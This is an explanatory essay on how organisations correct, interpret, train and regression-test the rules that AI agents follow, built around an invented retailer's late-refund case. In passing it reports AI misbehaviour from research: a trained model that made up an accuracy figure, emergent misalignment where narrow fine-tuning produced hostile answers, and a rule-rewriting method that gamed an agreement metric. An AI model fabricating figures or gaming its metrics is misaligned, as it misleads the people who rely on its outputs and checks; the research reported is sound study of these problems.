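This comparison is better evidence for code than the SF Express one because both versions started from the same rules. Splitting each guideline into small questions probably accounts for some of the gain. The test covered one company and five agreements, and almost all the guidelines describe terms that somebody had already thought about, so the result is weak evidence about edge cases.

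### Correcting one rule without damaging others

An advantage of written rules is that people can read them and object. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) measured how much a short objection can achieve. In their system, a language model writes patterns that find certain kinds of text, and the patterns then run without the model. They tested it mainly on finding personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

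One rule was meant to find quantities, but it also picked up case numbers such as 1432/03, because they look like fractions. It had matched only two passages in the data used to check the rules, both correctly, so it appeared perfect. On the test data it scored 5.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that is high only if a system finds most of what it should and little else.

The researchers wrote one sentence explaining that numbers in this form are never quantities, and one sentence about each of two other rules. The model revised the rules in 92 seconds. The score for quantities rose to 35.6, and the scores for the other two kinds of text rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points. The score for demographic details, which nobody had mentioned, fell by 2.7 points. Scores vary by about three points between runs, so the fall may be chance, but it is a reason to check rules that a correction was not meant to change.

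Letting a model revise its own rules is riskier. In a separate comparison, the first set of rules scored 74.2 on text with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers. Revising them to fix observed errors lowered the score to 63.2, because the new patterns fitted those errors too closely. When the system kept a revision only if it passed a check on held-out data, the score rose to 83.5. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are well beyond the usual variation.

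People can also overcorrect rules, even when they look carefully at the errors. In a smaller test by Zha and colleagues, models had to decide whether a statement was hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The first revision of the rules fixed a common mistake but made the models too quick to find hearsay. Opus 4.6's accuracy on statements offered for some other purpose fell from 92.9% to 50.0%. A second revision drew a finer distinction and raised it to 100%. There were only 14 such statements, and the researchers had used some of the test errors to write the first revision, so the final scores are probably too high.

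At SF Express, someone replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without testing the change first. Average accuracy fell to about 67% on both the refinement cases and a held-out set, lower than when the models had no rules.

Rules like RuleChef's also leave many cases uncovered. On bank customers' questions, 126 patterns were right 97.6% of the time when they applied, but they covered only 62.5% of the questions. A pattern that looks for the word "promised" would probably miss "your colleague said this would be fine".

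### When one case should change a rule

The remaining question is what to do with a single override. Malik and colleagues describe three disputed results, only one of which led to a rule change.

In the first, a question to the model asked whether the agreement required people to mark information as confidential at the time of disclosure, but the timing did not matter. The researchers reworded the question and did not change the rule.

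In the second, the model had read the agreement correctly, but the formula for combining the facts flagged too much. The researchers simplified the formula and tested it on several differently structured clauses instead of only the disputed one.

In the third, the rule worked as intended. The lawyers looked at the whole agreement and decided that the flagged clause needed no action. They recorded an exception for that agreement and kept the rule, because changing it might have made it too narrow for later agreements.

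The retailer can sort its overrides in the same way. If the agent miscounted the days or overlooked the promise, the retailer should fix that step. If the manager refunded a customer because the tills had broken down, the retailer should record the refund as a favour and keep the 30-day rule. It should change the rule only if the agent had the facts right and the reason for the override would also apply to other customers.

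One case can be enough to correct a rule that misstates the policy, because the case can expose the mistake and the owner can confirm the right wording. The day-34 refund is harder because it doesn't show what should replace the 30-day rule.

Suppose another late customer with a promise appears, and let g be the chance that the retailer would want to refund her too. As in the earlier examples, a wrong refusal costs $200, a wrong refund costs $30, a review costs $5, and the reviewer is always right.

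| What the agent does with the next such customer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Refuses, under the old rule | $200 × g |
| Refunds, under a new rule | $30 × (1 − g) |
| Asks a manager | $5 |

Asking costs least when g is between 2.5% and about 83%, and after one unexplained approval g is very probably in that range. The best first change is therefore an exception that refers late customers to a manager if they have been promised something, much as the pathologists marked some results for checking. If one in 10,000 requests comes from such a customer, the exception costs $5 per 10,000 requests.

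The retailer could wait until enough approvals had accumulated to justify automatic refunds, but it would wait a long time. RuleChef discounts rules that have little evidence behind them by using a standard statistical formula, the Wilson lower bound. If a manager approves n cases out of n, the lower end of the usual 95% interval for her approval rate is

n / (n + 3.84)

One approval gives 21% and five give 57%. The figure passes 83% only after 20 approvals in a row, which would take about 200,000 requests for a case that occurs once in 10,000. SF Express starts a new round of corrections after five similar errors. That threshold is sensible for common mistakes, but reaching it here would take about 50,000 requests.

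Getting an explanation from the right person is much faster than inferring a rule from a run of approvals. If the owner of the returns policy decides that a confirmed promise extends the deadline by two weeks for unused items, the retailer can change the rule after one case, because she has the authority to set it. She should first see which stored cases would come out differently under the new rule, in case one of them reminds her of something she left out.

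Average accuracy is the wrong test for a rule about a rare kind of case. If that kind makes up one request in 10,000, the rule can raise accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a threshold of two points would reject even a perfect rule. The check in ripple-down rules is more suitable because it requires only that the new rule gives the expert's answer in the new case and doesn't change the answers in stored cases.

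## Ambiguous rules and training a model to follow them

Suppose the owner of the returns policy rules that a confirmed promise extends the deadline by two weeks for unused items. The day-34 refund is now routine, but the new rule is ambiguous in other cases. Someone has to decide whether a shop assistant who said "bring it back whenever you like" made a promise, and whether a coat worn around the house with the label still on is unused. The retailer can improve the rule's wording, tell the agent how to interpret it, or train a model on rules and decisions until it handles such cases without looking anything up.

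### Why clear words leave cases open

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard example of an ambiguous rule, a ban on vehicles in a park. He called clear cases, such as an ordinary car, the core of the rule, and doubtful cases, such as a bicycle or a toy car, its "penumbra". Hart later described this feature of rules as open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. No wording can remove it, because the people who write a rule cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the ones they did not foresee.

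Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with a harder case. Some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious whether the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was attacking the core, not the penumbra. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

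The invented day-34 request resembles Fuller's truck. It clearly missed the 30-day deadline, but it is unclear whether the retailer wants that deadline to apply to someone who relied on its staff.

Hart and Fuller also differed over what a judge should do when a rule doesn't settle a case. Hart thought the judge uses discretion, much as a legislator would. On that account, an agent that decides a doubtful refund is making policy, which it has no authority to do. Fuller thought the judge should look for the rule's purpose, which gives an agent more guidance, provided that somebody has recorded the purpose. For example, a refund limit written as "30 days, so that we can resell goods in the same season" would help the agent more than "30 days" alone.

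Hart reasonably thought that some of his opponents exaggerated how uncertain the law is because they studied difficult appeals. A retailer that reads only its override log could make the same mistake about a deadline that works well for nearly everyone.

### Precise rules and standards

The retailer could replace "30 days" with "a reasonable time". Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule and an open one a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires, which is in advance for a rule and when a case arises for a standard. He argues that rules therefore usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

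Let F be the extra cost of drafting a rule, a the cost of deciding one case under the standard, and b the cost of deciding it under the rule. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when

n > F / (a − b)

Suppose the owner and a lawyer spend $300 worth of time working out how long staff promises should last. A manager's review under the standard costs $5 per case, and applying the rule costs almost nothing, so the rule pays for itself after 60 cases. If such a case occurs once in 10,000 requests, that takes 600,000 requests. If the owner can settle the matter in one sentence that costs $20 of her time, the rule pays for itself after four cases, or 40,000 requests.

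This is why Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, concludes that rules suit frequent situations and standards suit situations that vary so much that any particular one is rare. He adds that the number of disputes is a poor measure of how often a situation arises. Few customers may argue about a promise, but every shop assistant about to make one would benefit from knowing how long it lasts. If it lasts "a reasonable time", the assistant and the customer both have to guess.

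Kaplow also separates how precise a rule or standard is from when its content is decided. Standards don't always produce subtler decisions than rules, though people often assume they do. A tax code can distinguish hundreds of facts, while a busy decision-maker applying a standard may consider only two or three. He describes precedent as partly converting a standard into a rule, and asks why anyone should wait for a case before doing so. Waiting may bring in more information, but a single case adds only one data point, and a deliberate study would usually add more. Asking managers about constructed cases is a way to do such a study with little effort.

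Language models change this calculation because a model can apply "a reasonable time" to a refund request for a few cents. This removes the $5 review, but also the person whose judgement the standard relied on. The cost then depends on whether the model interprets the standard as the retailer would. A first step towards finding out is to check whether different reasonable interpretations agree.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

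*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) presents such a measure. The researchers gave a model one rule and one conversation between a user and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's reply complied with the rule. They repeated the question under 12 different instructions for reading the rule. The "narrow" instruction was to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the "broad" one was to serve the rule's purpose. They adapted the other ten from principles that American courts use, such as treating anything a rule does not mention as outside it.

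Their measure of disagreement is entropy, which is zero when all the answers match and highest when they split evenly. If a share p of the readings give "yes", the entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the invented day-34 request, suppose that 11 readings of the returns policy lead to a refusal and one to a refund. Then p is 1/12 and D is about 0.41. Other splits give these values:

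| Split of the 12 readings | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | 0 |
| 11 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 to 2 | 0.65 |
| 9 to 3 | 0.81 |
| 8 to 4 | 0.92 |
| 6 to 6 | 1 |

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million real exchanges with chatbots. The researchers kept about 166,000 English conversations of moderate length and set aside 5,000 at random for the final test. The 56 rules were adapted from principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The researchers found the five rules with the highest average entropy on a sample of 1,000 conversations. For each of these rules, they collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning that at least four of the 12 readings disagreed with the rest. They used 20 of these conversations to prompt rewrites and another 20 to compare the rewrites.

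### Rewriting the rule

The researchers tried two ways of rewriting the rule. In the simpler one, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, received the rule with three disputed conversations and wrote ten new versions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each version under all 12 readings, and the version with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if a round lowered the average by less than 0.01.

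The alternative was to train the small model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each new version of

0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (similarity to the original wording)

A rewritten rule that cut the average entropy to 0.1 and had a similarity of 0.7 would score 0.86. The similarity term discourages the model from reaching agreement by writing a different rule altogether. The researchers trained some versions of the model on one rule each and another version on all five in turn.

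The table shows the best rewrites that most of the human checkers accepted, with their average entropy on the 5,000 held-out conversations. Reinforcement learning produced all of these rewrites.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
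| Privacy, property and similar rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small edits produced these large reductions. A single dissenting reading adds 0.41 to a conversation's entropy, so an average of 0.016 means all 12 readings agreed on at least 96% of conversations.

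### Fixing how to read the rule

A retailer cannot always change a rule's wording, for instance if a regulator wrote it. The researchers therefore also kept the wording of some rules and told the judges how to interpret them. This time the judges were five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, all since overtaken by newer models. Without guidance, 20 of the 56 rules had at least one model that disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models mostly leaned towards broad readings, but not for every rule.

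The researchers then gave all five models the same reading instruction and tested each of the 12 on the five most disputed rules.

| Rule for the chatbot's reply | Entropy with no instruction | Best instruction | Worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
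| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Almost any instruction helped a little, but none was best for every rule. The instruction to read broadly gave the lowest entropy for the rule about assumptions, but slightly more disagreement than no instruction for the rule about human control. The reductions were much smaller than those from rewriting, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different rules and judges.

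### Agreement on the wrong reading

An entropy of zero means that every reading of a rule gives the same answer, but nobody may want that answer. The rules "refuse every refund" and "refund only requests made by the end of day 30" are both unambiguous, and both deny the customer with the promise a refund.

The simpler rewriting method had this problem. He, Nadeem and colleagues asked seven people whether each rewrite had substantially changed the rule's meaning. The method's version passed this check by majority vote for only one of the five rules. It had turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every reply include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song. Reinforcement learning did better, and the model trained on all five rules passed every time. But most of the seven people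 said the model trained only on the rule about long-term risks had substantially changed that rule's meaning.

Even an accepted rewrite can change what a rule requires. A chatbot that gives someone a recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture. Most conversations in WildChat probably have nothing to do with torture, so much of the drop in entropy for that rule may come from clarifying that a response doesn't have to mention it. That clarification is useful, but it shows little about conversations where torture does come up. The same model also judged the rewrites during development and in the final test, so if it misunderstood a rule the same way in all 12 readings, the error would look like agreement.

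The researchers acknowledge that a consistent interpretation of a rule is not necessarily the one the rule's writer intended. Their method may be more useful to the retailer for finding doubtful cases than for resolving them. A model could apply both a narrow and a broad reading of the returns policy to each request and escalate when the answers differ, leaving the policy's owner to choose between the readings. The day-34 request would probably be escalated, since the policy's wording suggests a refusal but its purpose may favour a refund. In an exploratory test, three or four readings captured most of the disagreement that all 12 produced, so a few readings per request may be enough.

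### How rules and decisions enter the weights

In the methods described so far, the model reads the rule each time it needs it. Developers can also change the model's weights so that it behaves as the rule requires without having to read it. They have four main ways of doing this and often combine them.

The most direct method is to train on decided cases. The software shows the model a request with the answer that a person approved, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. The invented retailer could use its managers' past decisions and reasons. A model can also produce the examples. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model answers a problematic request, a copy of it criticises the answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the revised answers.

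Preference training uses comparisons instead of model answers. A person or a model picks the better of two replies, and software fits a score r to each reply, usually so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the judge prefers A about 73% of the time. Further training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring replies. The second stage of Constitutional AI works this way, with a model as the judge. Each comparison shows which reply the judge preferred but not why, so a manager who prefers a refund letter for its tone may also teach the model to give refunds.

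Developers can instead grade each answer against written rules and use the grade as the reward. For the retailer, a grader could check whether the agent found the promise, counted the days correctly and escalated when no rule covered the case. Nobody has to write the ideal reply, but the agent learns the grader's interpretation of the rules, including whether "whenever you like" counts as a binding promise.

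The remaining method is to train the model to reason from the policy text. OpenAI described a version called deliberative alignment in December 2024. A model writes out its reasoning with the relevant policy in its prompt, and a grader keeps the good attempts. Developers then train the model on these attempts with the policy removed from the prompt, so it learns to recall the policy and reason from it. The retailer's model may therefore keep recalling version 7 after the owner issues version 8. Training a model to reason from a policy also doesn't give it facts it lacks. The model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to escalate did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure.

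All four methods carry any ambiguity in the rules into the trained model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion over which outputs rank higher. After training, nobody can tell which of the model's habits came from the rules and which came from an annotator's own preferences.

### Testing a published specification for contradictions

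In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in the model spec, OpenAI's long document on how its models should behave. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor, but they chose OpenAI's document because they knew of no other detailed public specification at the time.

1. They took a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
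2. Models wrote requests in which the two values of a pair conflict, and then more pointed versions that favour one side. This produced over 410,000 scenarios. In one, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. Twelve models replied to each request. Another model scored every reply from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour).
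4. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more.
5. Three models, each from a different developer, judged whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with the spec. The majority decided.

In a random sample of scenarios, all five OpenAI models failed the check 1.1% of the time. The rate rose to 5.1% in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly with one another. The researchers argue that when very different replies all break the spec, the spec is probably at fault. One example is a request for information that has legitimate research uses but could also do harm. Helping may violate the safety principles, while refusing violates the instruction to assume good intentions.

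The test also revealed gaps in the spec. In one scenario, a user wanted to build weapons from household items for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. All the replies complied with the spec, so it gave no reason to prefer the helpful ones.

These failure rates depend on three judges who often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of replies, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. One judge accepted it because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories was not factual. If the spec's author had used either judge to grade training answers, the trained model would have learned that judge's view of what counts as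 factual.

The models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle these conflicts better. A retailer could still use the method, since it needs only a policy and a few different models. The retailer could generate requests in which generosity conflicts with preventing fraud, find the ones on which the models disagree, and take those to the owner before training a model.

### Twenty cases among 100,000

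Suppose 20 of the retailer's 100,000 past requests, or 0.02%, are late returns that a manager approved because of a promise. Training usually adjusts the model to reduce its average loss over these examples, where the loss on one example is −ln(q) and q is the probability the model gives to the correct decision.

If the model starts with q = 0.1 on all 20 cases, the most that learning them perfectly can take off the average is

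20 × 2.30 / 100,000 ≈ 0.00046

The model can reduce the average by the same amount by becoming slightly more confident about the routine cases, from 99% to about 99.05%. It can therefore do almost as well on the training objective while ignoring the promises. The data may also include several hundred late customers who had no promise and whom the managers refused, and these cases push the model towards refusing.

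A large model can still memorise 20 unusual examples if it sees them often enough. The retailer might therefore repeat each one 50 times, which raises their share to about 1%. But repetition adds no new information, so if most of the 20 customers happened to mention a holiday, the model may learn to refund people who mention holidays.

Cases that show where the exception ends would help more than copies. The retailer could pair each approval with an altered request that a manager has refused, such as the same promise on day 90. EDGEGEN's results with small models also hint that models may learn better from cases that challenge one rule at a time than from cases that challenge several.

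### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect holds across model families, sizes and training methods, and that researchers still disagree about its cause. The effect spreads unevenly, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that changing the learning schedule did not reduce the spread much unless the model also learned the narrow task less well.

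Training on 20 refunds is unlikely to turn an agent hostile, because these experiments used harmful data and a generous refund is not harmful. But the experiments do show that a model may generalise from its examples much more broadly than the trainer intended. The retailer's agent could plausibly become lenient about everything, including missing receipts and damaged goods.

When Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the difference as one of intent behind the examples. By analogy, training on "refund, because a colleague promised a return and the item is unused" may spread less widely than training on a bare "refund", since the reason gives the model a narrower explanation to learn. This would need to be tested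 on refunds.

### Undoing a lesson

If the owner changes her mind about promises after training, deleting a sentence from the policy will not be enough. If the retailer kept the data and the model from before training, it could retrain that model without the 20 cases. Otherwise it can train the current model on examples of the opposite decision, but that may introduce new errors, and nobody can be sure the model will no longer make the old decision.

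Editing the weights directly is not an easy solution either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the spread of bad behaviour to a pattern of internal activity that the model already had before fine-tuning. In its experiments, suppressing this pattern throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but editing the weights after training left the tendency in place. To use suppression during training, a retailer would have to know in advance what it wanted to prevent.

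Adapters partly solve this problem. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that developers train while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The retailer can switch an adapter off at any time, but this removes everything the model learned through it, so the retailer still cannot withdraw one precedent and keep the rest. Even the smallest adapters can also produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour on unrelated ones.

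Trained lessons also lack the fields that made the precedent record useful, such as an expiry date, a scope and the name of the person who decided. A lesson in the model's weights lasts until further training removes it. If the retailer moves to a new model, it can copy its written rules across the same day, but it has to repeat the training.

### What training can carry

However, written rules are limited to what people can put into words. An experienced manager can often tell a real promise from an invented one by reading the customer's message. If the retailer asks her how, she may mention a few signs, such as a name or a date, and miss most of what she responds to. Compton and Jansen observed the same thing about experts in 1990. A model trained on thousands of messages, each with her verdict, can pick up signs that she could not list.

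Written rules can also fail in ways that training might correct. An agent may read a rule and still not act on it, as with the service credits, and at SF Express strong models sometimes did worse with rules in the prompt than without. Training a model on correct decisions may make it apply a rule more reliably than another reminder would, and the agent then doesn't have to read a long policy for every request. The training data can come from ordinary work, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial at Airbnb, where feedback from support staff improved the models.

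All these benefits depend on having plenty of examples, which edge cases don't provide. But handling a rare case often requires a skill that is also needed in common ones. Late returns after a promise may occur once in 10,000 requests, while customers claim every day that somebody told them something. The retailer could train a model to judge how credible such claims are, using cases where staff checked what had happened, and use a written rule to decide what a customer is entitled to if her claim about a promise is credible.

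If the training data for that skill covers only claims that staff checked because they looked suspicious, the model will learn little about other claims. If the model learns from managers' impressions instead of checked facts, it may learn to treat fluent writing as a sign of honesty. A reader would probably notice that prejudice in a written rule but could easily miss it in the model's weights.

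## Testing a change before it goes live

An organisation can check a new rule, a stored precedent or a round of training for regressions by running the changed system on cases that people have already decided. The overall score is a poor guide to regressions on rare cases, though, because those cases barely affect it.

### How an average hides damage

Suppose the invented retailer tests a change on 1,000 cases, of which 990 are routine and 10 are rare.

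| | Right before the change | Right after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 990 routine cases | 90% | 92% |
| 10 rare cases | 60% | 20% |
| All 1,000 cases | 89.7% | 91.3% |

The agent now gets eight of the ten rare cases wrong instead of four, and its total score has gone up. Each group affects the total in proportion to its size, so the change in percentage points is

0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 40 ≈ +1.6

Even if the agent got all ten rare cases wrong, the total would still rise by 1.4 points.

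Model upgrades can also raise the average score while making performance worse on some questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken. They asked each model 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. The average score rose in six of their nine comparisons, and in each of those six, the newer model was reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. They chose tests on which the models had mixed results, so the share would probably be smaller on easier work.

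*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would predict which cases an upgrade will break, and found none that works universally. The retailer therefore has to rerun the cases and report the results for the rare ones separately.

### Turning reviewers' notes into tests

Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, describe a system at BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank, that maintains an AI agent's skill files and tests every change to them before it goes live. The agent audits payslips, tax forms and other documents submitted with mortgage applications. Both the agent and the maintenance system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded.

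New test cases come from reviewers' notes and overrides, automatic analysis of the agent's past work, and policy changes. When a policy changes, a model checks the new text for clauses that the skill files do not cover.

A model then writes each case as a description of what went wrong and a task with a right answer. In one example, the agent had calculated someone's base pay by multiplying the hourly rate by the hours, but the reviewer wanted the figure printed on the payslip. The test checks whether a fresh run of the agent records the printed figure without seeing the description of the mistake. The model is instructed to skip any note that does not contain enough information to establish the right answer.

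The invented retailer could turn its day-34 override into a test in the same way. It should add the day-90 refusal as a second test, because an agent that refunds everyone would pass the first.

### From several diagnoses to one edit

ESCROW improves the skill files in repeated rounds of editing:

1. The software divides the cases into batches and gives each batch to a separate copy of the model. Each copy looks for the cause of the failures and proposes changes to particular skill files.
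2. The software drops the proposed changes to any file that fewer than 40% of the copies wanted to edit.
3. Another model merges the remaining proposals into one plan and leaves out suggestions that only one copy made.
4. A model rewrites the files according to the plan. It also sees a few solved cases that depend on each file, so that it can avoid breaking them.
5. The agent attempts the test cases with the new files.

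The vote protects the files from a single bad diagnosis, but it could also block fixes for edge cases. Each copy gets different cases, so only one copy can find a problem that occurs once, and steps 2 and 3 will tend to remove its fix. For something like the ruling on staff promises, the retailer should probably edit the rule directly and use the tests only to check the result.

### A minimum pass rate for each category

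A new version has to pass a check before it can replace the old one. For every category c of cases, it must satisfy

new pass rate in c ≥ (1 − ε) × starting pass rate in c

where ε is the tolerance, normally 5%. In the averaging example, the rare cases start at 60%, so their minimum is 0.95 × 60% = 57%. The new version scores 20% and fails, whatever its total.

With ten cases, a 5% tolerance allows no losses, because a single loss would leave five right answers out of ten, which is below 57%. A retailer with so few cases should run each one several times, or it could reject a harmless change because of one unlucky run.

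The starting pass rate is the one at the beginning of the maintenance run. If each edit only had to keep a category's pass rate within 5% of its level after the previous edit, ten edits could reduce it to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original value. The starting pass rate resets with each run, so small losses could still add up over the years.

In one experiment, this check rejected four of nine new versions. All four had looked better than an existing candidate on total accuracy and cost. The evidence that the check improves the final version is weaker. That version passed 76.2% of held-out cases with the 5% tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and 74.3% with no minimum, so the 5% tolerance was ahead by only three or four cases out of 210.

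*FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system for answering questions about company filings, has a stricter check. A change must not worsen results on a protected set of high-risk cases and cases the system previously got right. The check also tests whether a new skill activates where it shouldn't. For the retailer, a rule about promised returns should not apply to a customer who was promised a delivery date.

### Retesting solved cases

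Later edits tend to undo earlier ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents long series of requests. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something that had worked before.

ESCROW therefore keeps a pool of solved cases. After each maintenance run, the cases that the winning version passes join the pool, and later versions must attempt a sample of them. Shu and colleagues tested the pool by replaying four successive 15-day periods of feedback, with 210 cases from each. The table shows how many of the cases seen so far the system still passed.

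| After round | With the pool | Without the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 70.0% |

The pool did not noticeably slow the learning of new cases. On separate held-out cases, the system with the pool scored 83.3% after the fourth round and the one without it scored 80.0%, a gap that could be due to chance. These results are good evidence that a pool protects the kinds of decisions it contains, but only weak evidence that it helps with others.

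The sample is half the size of the current set of cases, and it gives priority to cases that depend on the edited files. Sampling catches widespread damage well. If an edit breaks a fraction α of the cases that depend on a file, and the system retests n of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If an edit breaks 10% of cases (α = 10%), a sample of 20 (n = 20) has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. But if it breaks only one case out of 200, the same size sample has only a 10% chance of including it. The retailer has few enough precedents, 200, to retest them all. BMO's agent cost roughly $1.20 per attempt, so three attempts at each precedent would cost about $720. Refund requests should be cheaper because they involve less reading.

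### Results on held-out cases

Shu and colleagues compared ESCROW with other methods on 210 held-out cases, 70 in each of three categories. "General" cases are routine. In "hallucination" cases, the agent had given answers that the documents did not support. "Special" cases include edge cases that the policy does not explicitly cover.

| | General | Hallucination | Special | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
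| Raw model with the policies in its prompt | 58.6% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Skill files written by a model | 65.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| The same files edited by experts | 71.4% | 65.7% | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| AutoSkill, an earlier automatic method | 78.6% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 71.0% |
| ESCROW | 85.7% | 91.4% | 62.9% | 80.0% |

The improvement over the raw model is large, and feedback clearly supplied something the policies lacked. ESCROW's lead over AutoSkill is also hard to attribute to chance, since ESCROW passed 28 cases that AutoSkill failed and AutoSkill passed 9 that ESCROW failed. On special cases alone, ESCROW leads by only six.

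The special cases may be less like the day-34 refund than the category suggests. In one example, the agent should skip a check if the payslip does not show a certain total, which is closer to the unwritten conventions at SF Express than to an undecided question. The category also includes cases where the agent escalated even though the policy offered a way to finish the job. An organisation that wants some cases to reach a manager also needs tests in which escalating is the right answer.

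### One success in three tries

All these pass rates are pass@3, which counts a case as passed if the agent succeeds in at least one of three tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the chance that all k tries succeed is pᵏ.

| Chance of success in one try | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
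| 75% | 98% | 42% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 73% |

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends measuring whether at least one of several tries succeeds (pass@k) for tools that need only one success, such as a program that proposes several solutions and can test them. For agents that deal with customers, it recommends measuring whether every try succeeds. A customer who asks for a refund gets only one decision, so a correct decision on another try wouldn't help them.

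ESCROW's 62.9% on special cases is therefore consistent with a wide range of performance in live use. A single try would succeed 28% of the time if every case were equally hard, and 62.9% of the time if the agent always passed some cases and always failed the others. The true figure is probably in between.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently AI agents completed 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, with 20 tries at each. Software checked whether the agent had left the company's records in the right state. Claude Opus 5, a leading model from July 2026, succeeded in 66.5% of tries but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% on all 20 tries.

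A high pass@k with a low single-try score is still useful. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that it reveals solutions a system can produce, but not consistently. The retailer might then clarify the instructions instead of looking for missing knowledge.

### How little ten cases can show

A score on a few cases is a rough estimate of how the agent would do on other cases of the same kind. If the agent gets a share p of n cases right, the usual 95% range (the Wilson interval) is

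(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

| Cases right | 95% range |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 44 of 70 (ESCROW on special cases) | 51% to 73% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

An agent that gets all ten rare test cases right could still get one in four such cases wrong. Running the same ten cases 50 times each would measure precisely how the agent handles those ten, but would provide little evidence of how it handles other rare cases.

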